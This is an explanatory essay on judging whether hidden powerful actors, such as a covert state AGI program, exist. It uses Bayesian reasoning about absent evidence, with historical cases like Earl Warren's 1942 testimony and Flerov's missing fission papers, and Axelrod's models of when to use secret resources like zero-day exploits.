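# Reasoning about hidden powerful actors: when seeing nothing is evidence, and when it is not

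## What is a hidden actor, and how does evidence bear on one?

A hidden actor is a person, group, state or organisation that can produce large effects and tries to conceal its existence, capability or activity. Spy agencies, secret weapons laboratories and terrorist cells are examples, and so would be a government that secretly trained a powerful AI system in an underground data centre. Reasoning about hidden actors is harder than most reasoning about unseen things because the actor works against the search, for example by moving when someone comes looking.

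Two assessments of China illustrate the difficulty. Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive work. In early 2025, *An anon asks the question*, in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, staged a debate between a Believer, who held that China was racing to build AGI, and a Skeptic. It sided with the Skeptic that China had "no moonshot AGI project, no centralized push". *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, by Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, examined a high-security complex of about 1,500 acres with signs of underground construction. Webster found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but added that a leadership committed to a covert program would conceal the evidence, so the complex might still shelter an AGI data centre.

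So neither observer saw any sign of a program, but one concluded that there was none and the other went on suspecting one. People disagree in the same way about the US government. In *does the usg have access to smarter models than the labs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant reports meeting people who believe that it has secret AI models stronger than those of the leading AI companies. Someone replied that this is very unlikely because no government could hide that much computing hardware, money and talent.

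### What an actor can hide, and from whom

Part of the disagreement over China arises because the sides are talking about different things. An actor can hide its existence, so that outsiders don't know there is anyone to look for. An actor that everyone knows exists can still hide its capability (what it could do), its activity (what it is doing now) or its intent (what it wants to do). Evidence about one of these is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

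ChinaTalk's essay considers only intent. Its evidence is official speeches, investors' behaviour and funding notices, including one for a ministry program for data centres with only 1,024 AI chips each. This evidence counts against an open national drive towards AGI, but much less against the secret facility Webster has in mind, because a government with such a facility might well keep giving the same speeches about factory automation. The Believer in the debate makes a similar point, dismissing one cautious official statement as diplomatic rhetoric meant to avoid alarming the Americans.

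A single observation can bear on several of these properties at once. In early 2025, according to the Skeptic, nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 AI chips, as US companies were. The Skeptic attributed this to intent, saying that China had added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but had spread them across small sites because no investor believed in AGI strongly enough to gather them. The Believer attributed it to capability, saying that US export controls had kept the best chips out of China. Webster's reasoning would also allow that a large cluster exists and outsiders haven't seen it. The observation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

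Interpretations of an actor's intent also go out of date. In 2023, China's Politburo first used a term that can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", and a follow-up article in the party press favoured the milder sense. By 2026, as ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports, the new Five-Year Plan listed AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so the milder sense could no longer be assumed. China's AGI effort still looked like a bottom-up movement rather than a centrally run program like the Manhattan Project.

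It is often harder to judge how capable a hidden actor is than whether it exists. A satellite photograph can show a data centre but not how good the software inside it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance, notes that models a developer keeps secret and uses only internally are harder to monitor than models it has released. The ways it lists to learn about them include hacking, spies, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors. In the LessWrong reply, the writer doubts that any government has built a stronger model than the companies have, but sees a really good chance that US agencies can use less restricted versions of the companies' own models. Evidence against a secret laboratory would not rule out secret access of this kind.

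In *Deep Secrecy*, a legal study of government secrets, Pozen (2010) calls a secret shallow when the public knows that officials are withholding something but not what it contains. Photographs of detainee abuse are a shallow secret if people know that an agency is withholding them, but a deep secret if people have no idea that the agency has any such evidence. The distinction goes back to the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who pointed out that only the target of a shallow secret can decide whether to try to uncover it. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her can ask what happened there. If she never learned of the meeting, she doesn't know to ask, so having found nothing out is very weak evidence that no meeting took place.

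US defence doctrine makes a similar distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service, a clandestine operation conceals the activity itself, whereas a covert operation conceals who sponsors it. Blowing up a bridge is covert, for example, if everyone can see the damage but nobody can tell who ordered it. In everyday use, a covert program is any organised effort whose existence or purpose someone deliberately conceals from some audience, which includes both kinds of operation.

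Who a secret is kept from matters as much as what is hidden. Pozen places each secret on a continuum according to how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A program can be a deep secret from the public but well known to a rival state's intelligence service. It can also be a secret from its own staff, if each of them builds one component and never learns what the whole is for. The US Congress may be notified of clandestine activities that voters never hear about. "Nobody knows of any such program" therefore usually means that nobody has reported one in newspapers or published research. Different evidence bears on whether foreign spies or the program's own engineers know of it.

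### What "conspiracy theory" means

People often dismiss a claim about a hidden actor by calling it a conspiracy theory. In its neutral sense, the term means any explanation, true or false, that attributes events to a group secretly acting together. Dentith and Keeley, in *The applied epistemology of conspiracy theories*, give three conditions for a conspiracy: some agents have or had a plan, they took steps to minimise public awareness of it, and they had some goal. These conditions cover disinformation campaigns, secret meetings about a hostile takeover, and surprise parties. Some philosophers would exclude surprise parties by requiring that the plotters mean harm.

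In everyday speech, "conspiracy theory" is an insult. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* quotes Wikipedia's July 2019 definition, under which a theory qualifies only "when other explanations are more probable". Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, defends a similar pejorative definition, mainly because it is closest to what people mean by the term. Historians don't call the accepted account of Caesar's murder a conspiracy theory, although it describes a conspiracy, and people who think the moon landing was a hoax don't apply the label to their own view. Experiments by the philosophers Napolitano and Reuter also found that the ordinary concept implies defective evidence or reasoning.

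Boudry is probably right about usage. But a pejorative definition is a poor tool for finding out whether a hidden actor exists, because we have to judge the explanation before we can apply the label. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Watergate, the burglary and cover-up that brought down President Nixon, does not count as a conspiracy theory under the Wikipedia wording. An observer in 1972 would have had to know how the affair turned out before deciding whether the term applied. The philosopher David Coady instead defines conspiracy theories as explanations that contradict the official one, which makes the label depend on what officials say at the time. With the neutral definition, we can call an explanation a conspiracy theory and then use the evidence to judge whether it is true. In a doctoral thesis at Lund University, Tsapos also argues for a neutral definition, chosen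 for its usefulness in research, but warns that definitions can be too broad as well.

Some claims about hidden actors are not conspiracy theories even in this sense. A conspiracy theory is an explanation of an event, such as an assassination, as the work of plotters, but people often suspect that some state is secretly building AGI even when they have no event to explain.

### How evidence changes a probability

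A medical test is a simple example of how evidence should change a belief. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,000 women who have a mammogram, an X-ray screening for breast cancer. Ten of them have cancer, and the test detects 9. It also gives a false alarm to 89 of the 990 healthy women.

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
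|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No cancer | 89 | 901 | 990 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Before the test, the probability that a given woman has cancer is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before considering a piece of evidence. If her test is positive, she is one of the 98 women who test positive, of whom 9 have cancer, so the probability rises to about 9%. This is the posterior, the probability after considering the evidence. Many people expect a far higher figure because the test catches 90% of cancers. They overlook the false alarms among the much larger number of healthy women.

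The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the result should move the estimate. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A positive test has a probability of 90% in a woman with cancer and 9% in a woman without, so the ratio is 10. Bayes' rule, the formula behind the table, then takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

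The prior odds of cancer are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 10, the ratio for a positive test, gives odds of 10 to 99, which is again a probability of about 9%. A negative test has a ratio of about one ninth (10% divided by 91%), which lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.1%, the 1 woman in 902. An observation that is equally probable either way, such as the weekday of the appointment, has a ratio of 1 and should not change the probability. Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more probable under one hypothesis than under its rivals.

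The prior matters as much as the ratio. Suppose a clinic sees only women at high risk, and 100 in every 1,000 of them have cancer. The same test now yields 90 true positives and 81 false ones, so a positive result means a 53% chance of cancer rather than 9%. Two doctors who agree about the test could therefore correctly reach very different conclusions about their patients, because the patients' prior risks differ.

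Counting cases out of 1,000, a format psychologists call natural frequencies, makes this kind of reasoning easier. Feufel and colleagues tested 577 final-year medical students in Germany before and after an hour's training. Before the training, 68% solved a problem stated in natural frequencies and only about a third solved one stated in percentages. Afterwards, 89% and 64% did. Each format was tested with a different problem, so some of the gap may be due to the problems themselves. *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions* summarises a meta-analysis of 35 studies that also found an advantage for natural frequencies but much lower scores, with about 24% correct answers compared with 4% for probabilities. Most people got the answer wrong even with natural frequencies, which is a reason to write the numbers down.

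The dispute about secret AI programs has the same structure. The hypothesis is that a covert program exists, and the observation is that nobody outside has seen a sign of it. Webster's remark about concealment implies a likelihood ratio close to 1, because if a program would hide its traces, seeing none is nearly as probable with the program as without it. The LessWrong reply implies a ratio far below 1, because its writer thinks people would have noticed spending and construction on such a scale. They disagree about the detection probability, which is the chance that an observer would have noticed the actor by now if it existed. That probability determines how strongly the absence of evidence counts against the actor's existence.

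They may also start from different priors. A prior for cancer comes from counting patients, but nobody has a complete count of secret programs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher M. R. X. Dentith thinks people usually set the prior for conspiracies too low because they underestimate how often conspiracies have happened.

### Missing a real actor and inventing a false one

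Someone judging whether a hidden actor exists can miss a real one, just as the test misses one woman's cancer in the table. They can also conclude that one exists when it doesn't, as in the 89 false alarms.

Both errors have done great harm. The plot behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Boudry lists among history's real conspiracies, killed nearly 3,000 people because nobody uncovered it in time. As an example of the opposite error, Brown and Key (2019) recall in *You look but do not find* that the US senator Joseph McCarthy reportedly named someone as a communist because there was "nothing in the files to disprove his Communist connections". Many Americans lost their jobs and reputations to such accusations in the early 1950s. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

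With a given body of evidence, guarding against one error means accepting more of the other. A doctor who treats fainter shadows on an X-ray as suspicious will miss fewer cancers but frighten more healthy women. More diagnostic evidence can reduce both errors. Brown and Key put the burden of proof on whoever claims that the hidden thing is probable enough to take seriously. That is a sensible default for belief, but action also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A 9% chance of cancer is enough to justify a second test but far too small to justify surgery. Similarly, a small chance that a rival is secretly building AGI could justify a closer look at its power stations and chip imports without justifying a crash program in response. In early 2025, American officials were already speaking of an AI arms race, and some people were calling for a Manhattan Project for AI. If China was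 not racing, the United States was preparing to race a partly imagined opponent and might have given China a reason to start.

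## When is seeing nothing evidence that nobody is there?

Seeing no sign of a hidden actor is evidence that there isn't one whenever a sign would be more likely if the actor existed than if it didn't. The more likely we would be to detect the actor, the stronger this evidence is.

The well-known motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" seems to contradict this. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces its earliest known use to an 1895 dispute about how foreign boulders had reached England. Most geologists thought that glaciers had carried them. Henry Howorth doubted this, because a glacier should have left a ridge of debris at its front edge and he knew of none. He suggested that Danish pirates had used the boulders as anchors. The geologist Thomas Sheppard answered with the motto, which he credited to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Yet two years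 later Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some geologists believed that the sea had once covered the land, and Bell objected that it should then have left traces "in innumerable localities all over the country", when there were hardly any. This reasoning was better than the motto, because Bell asked how much evidence there should be before deciding what its absence meant.

### The rule for absent evidence

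To derive the rule, call the detection probability *d*, and let *f* be the probability of a false alarm, in which observers report a sign although no actor exists. Silence then has a probability of 1 − *d* if the actor exists and 1 − *f* if it doesn't, so its likelihood ratio is

(1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)

This is below 1, and silence therefore lowers the probability of the actor, exactly when *d* is greater than *f*. If false alarms are very rare, the ratio is roughly 1 − *d*. Starting from a prior of 10%, silence then has these effects:

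| Detection probability | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of the actor after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

In the row for 0.5, an observer who starts at 10% has a 5% chance of seeing a sign, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 95% chance of seeing nothing, which would lower it to 5.3%. The average of 100% and 5.3%, weighted by those chances, is 10% again. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, points out that a prior is always a weighted average of this kind. If seeing a sign would raise the probability, not seeing one must lower it, at least a little. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, uses the term "risk principle" for the rule that an experiment that could confirm a hypothesis must also be able to count against it.

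Taken literally, then, the motto is false. The philosopher Elliott Sober attributes its popularity to the many cases where evidence was unlikely to turn up even if the thing existed. Few animals become fossils and diggers find few of those, so failing to find a fossil of an intermediate species is only weak evidence that the species never existed. People don't mind treating evidence that weak as no evidence at all.

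*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) sets out three conditions for the rule. The reasoner must be uncertain to begin with, the evidence sought must be more probable if the hypothesis is true, and the reasoner must take account of everything else they know. In one example, someone searches for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. A lack of tracks is normally evidence that no bear has visited. But someone who never looks outside learns nothing from seeing no tracks, because they would see none whether or not a bear came. Someone who looks carefully also learns nothing if a friend staying in the cabin always covers up any tracks. A hidden actor also tries to cover up evidence, but usually doesn't fully succeed.

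People can also mistakenly count missing evidence on only one side. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that, under fairly weak conditions, failing to find a good argument for a claim lowers its probability. The main conditions are that the claim is more probable the more good arguments for it exist, and that people are more likely to have found one if there are many. The same proof applies to the opposite claim, so failing to find a good argument against the original claim can raise its probability. Someone who points out that there is no evidence for a secret laboratory, but ignores that there is also no evidence against it, such as an inspector's report of an empty building, is leaving out relevant information.

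### Earl Warren's ominous silence

A well-known argument from silence appears in *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*. On 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Warren warned a congressional committee in San Francisco of sabotage by Californians of Japanese descent. He acknowledged that there had been none so far, but called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that the sabotage was "timed just like Pearl Harbor was timed". The chairman suggested that saboteurs would be foolish to reveal themselves now. Warren agreed, adding that scattered attacks would have put California on alert and spoiled any larger one.

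Neither the FBI nor the military had found evidence of sabotage (Los Angeles Times, 2021), but the US government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens, and held them in camps. In the early 1980s a federal commission concluded that there had been no documented act of sabotage or espionage by Japanese Americans on the West Coast.

In a 1988 textbook, the psychologist Robyn Dawes used Warren's argument as an example of fitting evidence to a hypothesis after the fact. (Dawes called Warren the governor, an office he won only later, and had a questioner bring up the lack of sabotage.) Yudkowsky explains the error using probability. A lack of sabotage is more likely if there is no fifth column (a hidden group of enemy supporters) than if there is one, even though a fifth column might well delay its sabotage. The lack of sabotage should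 therefore have made Warren less confident that a fifth column existed.

This analysis compares only two hypotheses and misses part of Warren's reasoning. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a later discussion of the essay, distinguishes a network that is already active from one that is lying low and preparing. The table uses an invented prior for each hypothesis and assumes that an active network would have had only a 20% chance of causing no visible sabotage by February 1942, while a waiting network would certainly have caused none.

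| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of silence | Prior × probability of silence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 93.8% |
| Active network | 5% | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Waiting network | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 5.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.96 | 100% |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.96, gives the posterior. The probability that there is any network falls from 10% to about 6%, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. But if there is a network, the probability that it is waiting rises from 50% to about 83%. So Warren was right that silence made any existing network more likely to be a disciplined one saving itself for a big attack, but wrong if he took the silence as evidence that a network existed. "No network" was 18 times as probable as "waiting network" before the silence and is still 18 times as probable after it, because silence was equally likely under both hypotheses.

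Silence could also be ominous in the sense of increasing the damage California should expect. With the numbers above, that happens only if a waiting network would do more than 19 times as much damage as an active one. Even then, the expected damage rises by at most about 4%.

Warren's argument looks better with different priors. A biographical essay on the history site Bunk quotes his warning from the spring of 1941, before the United States was at war, that the totalitarian powers were already attempting fifth column activities in the country. In his testimony he said that to assume the enemy had planned no sabotage was to "live in a fool's paradise". If someone gave 10% to "no network" and 45% to each kind of network, that silence would lower their probability of any network only from 90% to 84%, and raise their probability of a waiting network from 45% to 70%. Warren's words are close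 to what follows from Bayes' rule with those priors.

In that case Warren's mistake was in his prior, for which he had poor evidence. He relied heavily on maps showing that people of Japanese descent lived or farmed near airfields, power lines and landing beaches. When a congressman asked whether they might have bought land near aircraft factories simply because they were shrewd investors, Warren said it was possible but that he doubted it.

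Assuming that a waiting network is certain to stay silent also becomes less reasonable over time. Warren said that nobody knew when the attack would come. If a waiting network had a 10% chance of striking in any given month, it would have a 28% chance of staying quiet for a year and an 8% chance of staying quiet for two. Long silence would then be evidence against the waiting network too. Believers can avoid this conclusion by postponing the expected date each time it passes, which is one way a theory becomes self-sealing.

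### How failed searches add up

A single failed search rarely settles whether a hidden actor exists, but many failed searches can. If ten analysts search in unrelated ways, and each has a 30% chance of finding an actor that is there, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. Ten failures would then lower a 10% prior probability that the actor exists to about 0.3%.

That calculation assumes that one analyst's failure has nothing to do with another's. Hidden actors try to make sure that it does, since one good cover story or one well-placed double agent can mislead everybody at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the actor has a deception in place that defeats every search, and that otherwise each search works as before. The chance that all ten miss the actor is then

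0.2 + (0.8 × 0.028) = 0.22

or about 22%, eight times the earlier figure. It stays above 20% however many searches follow, so a prior of 10% can never fall below about 2.2%.

The kind of search tried next therefore matters more than the number already done. If the actor exists and ten searches have missed it, there is a 90% chance that deception is the reason. An eleventh search of the same kind would reduce the chance of having missed the actor only from 22.3% to 21.6%. A search that the deception doesn't affect, with the same 0.3 chance of success, would reduce it to 15.6%. If the deception consists of false documents, for example, measuring a building's electricity use is more useful than reading another thousand documents.

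Searches can share a blind spot even when nobody is deceiving anyone. The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a fisherman whose net lets small fish slip through. He catches only large fish, however many small ones are in the water. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and Sober uses fishing as an example of it. In a blog post on the motto, the mathematician Cook gives an example from astronomy. The first planets astronomers found around other stars were all huge, but nobody concluded that small ones were rare, because the methods of the time could detect only huge ones.

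An observer's own survival can also filter what she observes. If expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss, she will suspect that they meant to. But she could not have observed being hit, because she would be dead. Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, argues that Sober's earlier account of selection effects would forbid obviously sound inferences like hers. The dispute is about whether to treat her survival as background knowledge. If she takes it for granted, it has a probability of 1 under either hypothesis and is not evidence for either, but if she treats it as something she has just learned, it is strong evidence that they missed on purpose. Weisberg's position seems more sensible here, since the prisoner was alive before the shots and had every reason to expect to die. By the same reasoning, people who have lived through a period in which a hidden enemy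 could have killed them may count their survival as evidence about that enemy.

Cook mainly discusses a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If researchers test *N* randomly chosen cases and find no example of something, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 3 in *N* cases. For example, if none of a thousand tumours has a certain mutation, probably fewer than 0.3% of such tumours have it. Finding no examples is good evidence that something is rare, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't exist. A commenter under the post imagines a box of a million marbles, only one of them black. Someone who draws a thousand at random, putting each back, will miss the black one 99.9% of the time.

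A single secret facility resembles the black marble more than the mutation. An analyst would learn almost nothing about whether it exists by checking a thousand random buildings in a large country, but might learn a great deal by checking the twenty sites with enough electricity to run it.

### When silence makes an actor more probable

Warren wanted silence to count as evidence of a hidden actor. It can, if silence is more likely when the actor exists than when it doesn't. That requires something normally present to stop, and the actor to be a good explanation for why it stopped.

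In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign physics journals in a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by anything, and he wanted to see how scientists abroad had responded. He found no response and hardly any new papers on nuclear fission, a subject that had filled the journals in 1939. Flerov inferred that other countries had made the work secret because it could lead to a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. He was right about the secrecy. American physicists had been withholding fission papers since 1940, and the United States was building up the Manhattan Project.

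If the papers had a 90% chance of disappearing with a secret bomb program and a 10% chance without one, the likelihood ratio is 9, and their disappearance would raise a 20% prior probability of a program to 69%. The 10% allows for innocent explanations, since the war had disrupted publishing and drawn many physicists into radar work. Those causes should have reduced the number of papers in other branches of physics too, so the more the gap was confined to fission, the harder it was to explain without a secret program.

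Warren also treated a lack of informants as evidence. He had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about disloyalty. All of them said no, which Warren found "almost unbelievable" because German and Italian residents often came forward. Flerov's similar reasoning worked because physicists would have gone on publishing about fission if nobody was building a bomb, so the end of the papers needed explaining. But residents of a loyal community would have had no disloyalty to report, so the lack of informants was evidence of a plot only if Warren also assumed that the whole community was hiding something.

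The same silence can also make one suspect less likely and another more likely. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", which Stephens mentions, a dog does not bark on the night of a crime. Sherlock Holmes concludes that the culprit was someone the dog knew, because it would have barked at a stranger.

### How people judge arguments from silence

"This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" can be a good argument if researchers have tested the drug properly. It has much the same form as "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't", a stock example of the "argument from ignorance", which logic textbooks have long listed as a fallacy. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) proposed that such arguments vary in strength with the probabilities involved, and that the textbook examples are merely weak ones.

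In their experiment, people read short dialogues in which one character tried to convince another. Readers found arguments from positive evidence more convincing than arguments from missing evidence. They also found an argument more convincing when it cited 50 tests rather than one, and when the listener already leaned towards its conclusion. Bayes' rule predicts all three results under ordinary conditions.

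*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) repeated the study with new topics, such as the privatisation of public transport, and varied the reliability of the source instead of the number of tests. Seventy-three students and staff at Cardiff University rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21. The other differences were much smaller. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, and the averages for stronger and weaker prior belief were 4.47 and 4.32.

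Their second experiment, with 72 students, tested the form of the ghost argument, in which the lack of a denial supports a positive claim. The researchers' example is a colleague, Smith, who hasn't said that he is *not* coming to the staff picnic. If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, his silence is no evidence that he is coming. If everyone has replied, Smith included, he must be coming, since he would otherwise have said that he wasn't. The argument gets stronger as the record of replies becomes more complete.

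One of the four topics in the experiment was whether newspaper archives showed that two countries had a secret treaty. Some participants read that the treaty didn't exist because no article reported it, while others read that it did exist because no article denied it. Their ratings of the two arguments did not differ significantly, which is reasonable because journalists may know little about whether a secret treaty exists. In contrast, participants found it fairly convincing (6.16 out of 10) that a book was on the library shelf because the catalogue had no entry saying it was off the shelf.

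These results suggest that people without special training respond to the right features of an argument from silence. They don't show that people judge its strength correctly, because the participants rated arguments on a scale instead of estimating probabilities. Also, unlike a hidden actor, nobody in the dialogues could tamper with the evidence.

### When nobody knows the detection probability

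All the calculations so far use a made-up detection probability. Strevens raises this objection in reply to Sober. The chance of missing a fossil that exists depends on where the animals lived, how their remains were preserved and where the expedition dug, and researchers disagree about every step. They can agree that a failed dig counts against the animal's existence but not on how much, so they cannot tell whether it never existed or they "have not looked nearly hard enough". Finding a fossil would settle the question however unlikely the find was, because an animal that never existed cannot leave one.

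Strevens concludes that the motto may mean that a failed search is not *objective* evidence of absence. He admits that this interpretation leads to a rather extreme view, on which no amount of fruitless searching would count as scientific evidence unless the search covered every possible place.

A less drastic response is to use a range. If informed people put the detection probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9, silence lowers a prior of 10% to somewhere between 8.2% and 1.1%. Someone who would act only if the probability were above 20% doesn't need a more precise estimate, but someone whose threshold is 5% would need to find out how good the observers are.

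When the detection probability is uncertain, its average is enough for one search but not for several. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9, so the average is 0.55. Using the average gives a 0.03% chance that ten searches all miss the actor. The correct figure is about 5.4%, more than 150 times as high, because if the observers are poor, they are poor in all ten searches. Doubt about the detection probability has much the same effect as a shared deception, and people who multiply their best guesses together will be far too confident that nobody is there.

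We can sometimes narrow the range. Brewer describes an argument by the geologist Robert Stern about plate tectonics, the movement of the large plates that make up the Earth's surface. Certain rocks that form when plates collide are almost entirely missing from the record before about a billion years ago. Critics say erosion or heat may have destroyed them. Stern points to other traces of plate movement that survive from an earlier period, about 1.8 to 2 billion years ago. He reasons that if evidence survived from before and after the gap, it should have survived from the gap as well. This assumes that nothing unusually destructive happened in between, which geologists can investigate.

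Brewer thinks treating missing evidence as evidence is valuable even when researchers had little hope of finding any, mainly because it makes them state and test their auxiliary hypotheses, the extra assumptions that connect a theory to what they observe. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't make the absence stronger evidence. Analysts can borrow Stern's method by asking how often their satellites, informants and accountants noticed programs of similar size that are now known to have existed. The resulting rate will probably be too high, because it leaves out programs that nobody ever noticed.

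## Why would a capable actor do nothing visible?

The detection probability is the chance that the actor does something, multiplied by the chance that observers then notice it and recognise whose work it is. An actor with a 90% chance of acting in a given year and a 10% chance of being recognised if it acts has a detection probability of 9%. So does an actor with a 10% chance of acting and a 90% chance of being recognised. Outsiders usually see nothing in either case, although the first actor is disguising what it does and the second hardly does anything.

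Doing nothing can be sensible because using a secret advantage often destroys it. If a navy sinks every ship that an enemy mentions in coded messages, the enemy will change the code.

### When waiting pays

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) treated cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons as versions of the same problem. Using such a resource to surprise an opponent usually risks revealing it, so its owner has to choose between using it now and saving it for something more important.

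A dice game illustrates the choice between striking now and waiting, with each roll standing for the importance of the current event. A player who strikes collects twice the number rolled, in dollars, and stops. A player who holds back pays the number rolled and rolls again. Striking on the first roll, whatever it is, makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or more makes $8.25, the best possible average, but holding out for a six loses $3 because the player keeps paying for the smaller rolls.

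Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to hacking. Their resource is a way into a particular target's computers, often through a zero-day exploit, which takes advantage of a software flaw that the defenders don't yet know about. Three things determine when to use it:

- The stakes, *s*, are what the owner would gain by using the resource now. The owner knows today's stakes and how often higher ones occur, but not when they will occur.
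- Stealth, *S*, is the probability that the resource will still work next year if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence, *P*, is the probability that it will still work next year if the owner leaves it alone.

The best policy is to choose a threshold, *T*, and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. Let *p* be the chance that they do so in a given year, and *G* the average gain when they do. A discount factor, *w*, allows for the fact that a gain next year is worth less than the same gain today. The value of the resource, *V*, is then

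*V* = *p*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *p*)*wPV*

The left-hand part covers years when the owner uses the resource, and the right-hand part covers years of waiting. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *pG* / [1 − *wP* + *pw*(*P* − *S*)]

and the best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest. There is a simple way to check it. Using the resource now is worth *s* + *wSV*, and waiting is worth *wPV*, so the owner should act when

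*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The right-hand side is the future value that the owner expects to lose by acting.

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.4. For a threshold of 3, *p* is 2/3 and *G* is 4.5, so *V* is 3 / 0.52, or 5.77. Axelrod and Iliev give these values for all six thresholds:

| Act when the stakes are at least | Value of the resource |
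|---|---|
| 1 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 2.94 |

A threshold of 3 is best, but only narrowly. The check gives the same result, because 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77 is about 2.08, which is between 2 and 3.

Owners want both high persistence and high stealth, but the two have opposite effects on timing. If stealth in this example rose to 0.7, the owner should act every year, because the resource would probably survive. If persistence rose to 1 and stealth to 0.5, the owner should wait for a 4.

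An owner also has more reason to wait when very high stakes are possible but rare. Suppose the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the resource hardly ever expires (*P* = 0.99) but rarely survives use (*S* = 0.1). The formula then gives a threshold of 32, so the owner does nothing in five years out of six. Even if observers would notice any use, one quiet year would lower a 10% prior that such an owner exists only to 8.5%, and five quiet years would lower it to about 4%. For the owner in the table, who acts in two years out of three, one quiet year would lower the same prior to 3.6%.

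These results are only as good as the estimates of stealth and persistence. Axelrod and Iliev offer a few benchmarks. In one study, zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average. In a second study, others independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5% of hundreds of flaws in Chrome and Firefox within three years, which suggests a persistence close to 1. Both benchmarks are more than a decade old. Axelrod and Iliev point out that persistence falls as more people search for flaws, and that owners should then act sooner.

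### How well the model fits real attacks

The computer worm Stuxnet temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It relied on four zero-day exploits, so it probably had low persistence. It was also stealthy. It damaged centrifuges by speeding them up in short bursts, hid the change from the control panel and escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high, since delaying Iran would be worth much less once it could build a bomb. All of this favoured using the worm early, as the attackers apparently did.

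Some other attacks are harder for Axelrod and Iliev to explain. Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco reached 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. They attribute Iran's use of such a conspicuous weapon to high stakes, because Iran presumably wanted to show that it was not passive after Stuxnet. China's routine industrial espionage continued even though the stakes were modest and the victims often discovered it. They suggest that China may have expected its tools to expire soon or careless targets not to notice.

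The last case is economic. In September 2010, after Japan detained a Chinese trawler captain, China halted shipments of rare earths, which are minerals needed for electronics. China controlled 97% of the world's rare earth exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But importing countries then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not make the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for a bigger dispute.

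The cases illustrate the model but don't really test it, because Axelrod and Iliev already knew what each government had done when they estimated the stakes, stealth and persistence. They also treated the case that didn't fit, China's, as the government's mistake. They may be right. If so, real actors sometimes act too early, and observers should not assume that a capable actor will wait as long as it should.

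The model also implies that if a rival is saving its best resources for a crisis, a defender can't judge its own vulnerability from what happens in quiet times. Axelrod made a related point in 1979, that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large.

### Using a secret without revealing it

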